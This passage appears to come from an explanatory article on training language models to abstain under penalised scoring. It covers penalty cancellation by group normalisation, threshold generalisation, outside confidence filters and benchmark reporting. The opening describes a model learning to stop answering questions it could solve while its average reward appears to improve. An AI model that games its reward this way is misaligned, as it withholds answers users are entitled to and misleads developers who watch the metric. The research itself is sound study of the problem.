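Developers usually limit such changes by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that this safeguard fails under certain conditions, because the pull back towards the original model and the reward signal both shrink as the chance of answering approaches zero. The average reward rises towards zero at the same time, so a developer who watches only that number will see steady improvement.

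The proof does not fully cover ordinary language models, but the researchers also saw a model with 1.5 billion parameters stop answering questions it could still solve, within ten training steps. In a single run, a larger model eventually started answering again.

A common training method can also cancel the intended penalty. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Take eight attempts at one question, of which seven are abstentions and one is a wrong answer. The average reward is −L/8 and the standard deviation is L√7/8, so the wrong answer's adjusted reward is

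(−L + L/8) / (L√7/8) = −√7, or about −2.65.

L has dropped out, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. Once answers are rare, the model therefore learns as if the penalty were 1, whatever value the developer chose, and the break-even probability is 50%.

### One model for every penalty

An open rubric can state a different penalty for each question, so a single model has to adjust to each one. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by varying the penalty during training and stating it in the prompt. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, the model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with a 34-point difference between the separately trained models. A model trained with one average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better.

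Such training can carry over poorly to new thresholds. Moon trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. On new questions, the model answered 31% at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Training on four thresholds largely corrected this. The resulting model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, but at 75% it still did no better than a model that always abstained.

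Both versions' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made them answer about 93% of the questions at a threshold of 75%, whereas the version trained on two thresholds had answered 1% without that instruction. That version also abstained less than the original model when the prompt stated no rule, because Moon had trained it to answer in that case. The worry that caution on open rubrics might not carry over to ordinary conversations is therefore realistic.

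These experiments were small, and a large developer could train on far more questions, penalties and phrasings. For now, a fixed penalty looks easier to train for than a varying one. A developer could work around this by training several models and sending each question to the one trained for that question's penalty, but it would have to maintain them all.

### Moving the decision outside the model

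A developer can also let the model answer every question and use a separate program to decide which answers to show. The program needs an estimate of the chance that each answer is right, to compare with the break-even probability. If the penalty changes, the developer only has to change one number in the program, without training the model further.

Wang and colleagues tried this using the confidence that models stated in words. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, the method raised the ten models' average score from −0.73 to −0.19, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The models had therefore failed to act on useful information in their own stated confidence. All ten still scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

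In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared outside filters with training the model itself. They tested Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which had appeared in training. For the simpler of the two filters, they asked the model whether its own answer was true, then used 500 questions with known answers to convert its reply into a realistic probability. The other filter was a "learned selector", a copy of the model trained to recognise correct answers.

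The table averages the results over the two thresholds. A right answer scored 1 minus the threshold, a wrong answer scored minus the threshold, and an abstention scored 0, so answering raised the expected score only when the probability of being right was above the threshold. TriviaQA and NQ-Open are both sets of factual questions, but the researchers used only TriviaQA for training and calibration.

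| Method | TriviaQA: questions answered | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best of four training methods | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

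On TriviaQA, the selector did best. Compared with stating the threshold in the prompt, it produced about 30 fewer wrong answers and about 19 fewer right answers per hundred questions. The trained models also made far fewer errors than the original, but raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions they answered by only about two percentage points. This small drop occurred even in a version whose training reward did not depend on the stated threshold.

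On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than always abstaining. The selector had learned to judge answers to a different set of questions, and its probabilities were less reliable on NQ-Open. Moon had a similar problem with an outside filter. With the filter calibrated on TriviaQA, the model answered 29% of the questions in another set, PopQA, at a 75% threshold, and scored below a model that always abstained. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA worked better, because the filter then withheld too many answers rather than too few.

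Training the model itself sometimes transfers better than filtering its answers. Mohamadi and colleagues report that models trained on one set of medical questions showed the same trade-off between errors and abstentions on another. In mathematics, whenever errors carried a penalty, their trained models also outscored a model that answered only when its stated confidence was above a threshold. Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions, so their comparison does not show that filters are generally better than training.

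Che and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence, using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. A program applies the threshold only when someone uses the model. Because the model never abstains during training, it cannot learn to abstain on everything.

### What to publish besides the score

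Abstention may rise after a scoring change even if models are not adjusting to the size of the penalty. A benchmark organiser can test this by varying the stated penalty, as Kalai and colleagues propose, and publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each level. The same data would show how often a model abstains at a low penalty but answers at a higher one. Repeating the test with a few different phrasings would show how much the result depends on the prompt.

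The abstention rate also doesn't show whether the answers a model withholds would have been right. To find out, Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after every abstention. When they told GPT-5-mini to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but gave only 47% of those that would have been right. With a prompt that asked for its confidence, stated the scoring and urged it to be truthful, it withheld fewer of the wrong answers (64%) but gave more of the right ones (81%).

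Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, also wants leaderboards to publish measures of calibration. These would help to distinguish a model that cannot predict when it is likely to be wrong from one that can but answers anyway. Comparing a model's own decisions about when to answer with those of a simple filter on its stated confidence, as Wang and colleagues did, would show how many points the model loses by not acting on that confidence.

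Organisers would also need to grade more carefully. Moon found that an AI grader counted some replies as abstentions even though the model had not said at the start that it was abstaining. When the prompt lacked the "I abstain" line, 7.7% of replies were of this kind, while in another 12.7% the model had said at the start that it was abstaining. Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 answers that their automatic grader had marked wrong because they did not match the listed answers, and judged 40 of them to be correct. They did not choose the answers at random, so the true error rate may be lower, but each such mistake lowers the score more when there is a penalty. If 5% of a benchmark's listed answers are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 95 out of 100 with no penalty, 80 with a penalty of 3 and 50 with a penalty of 9.
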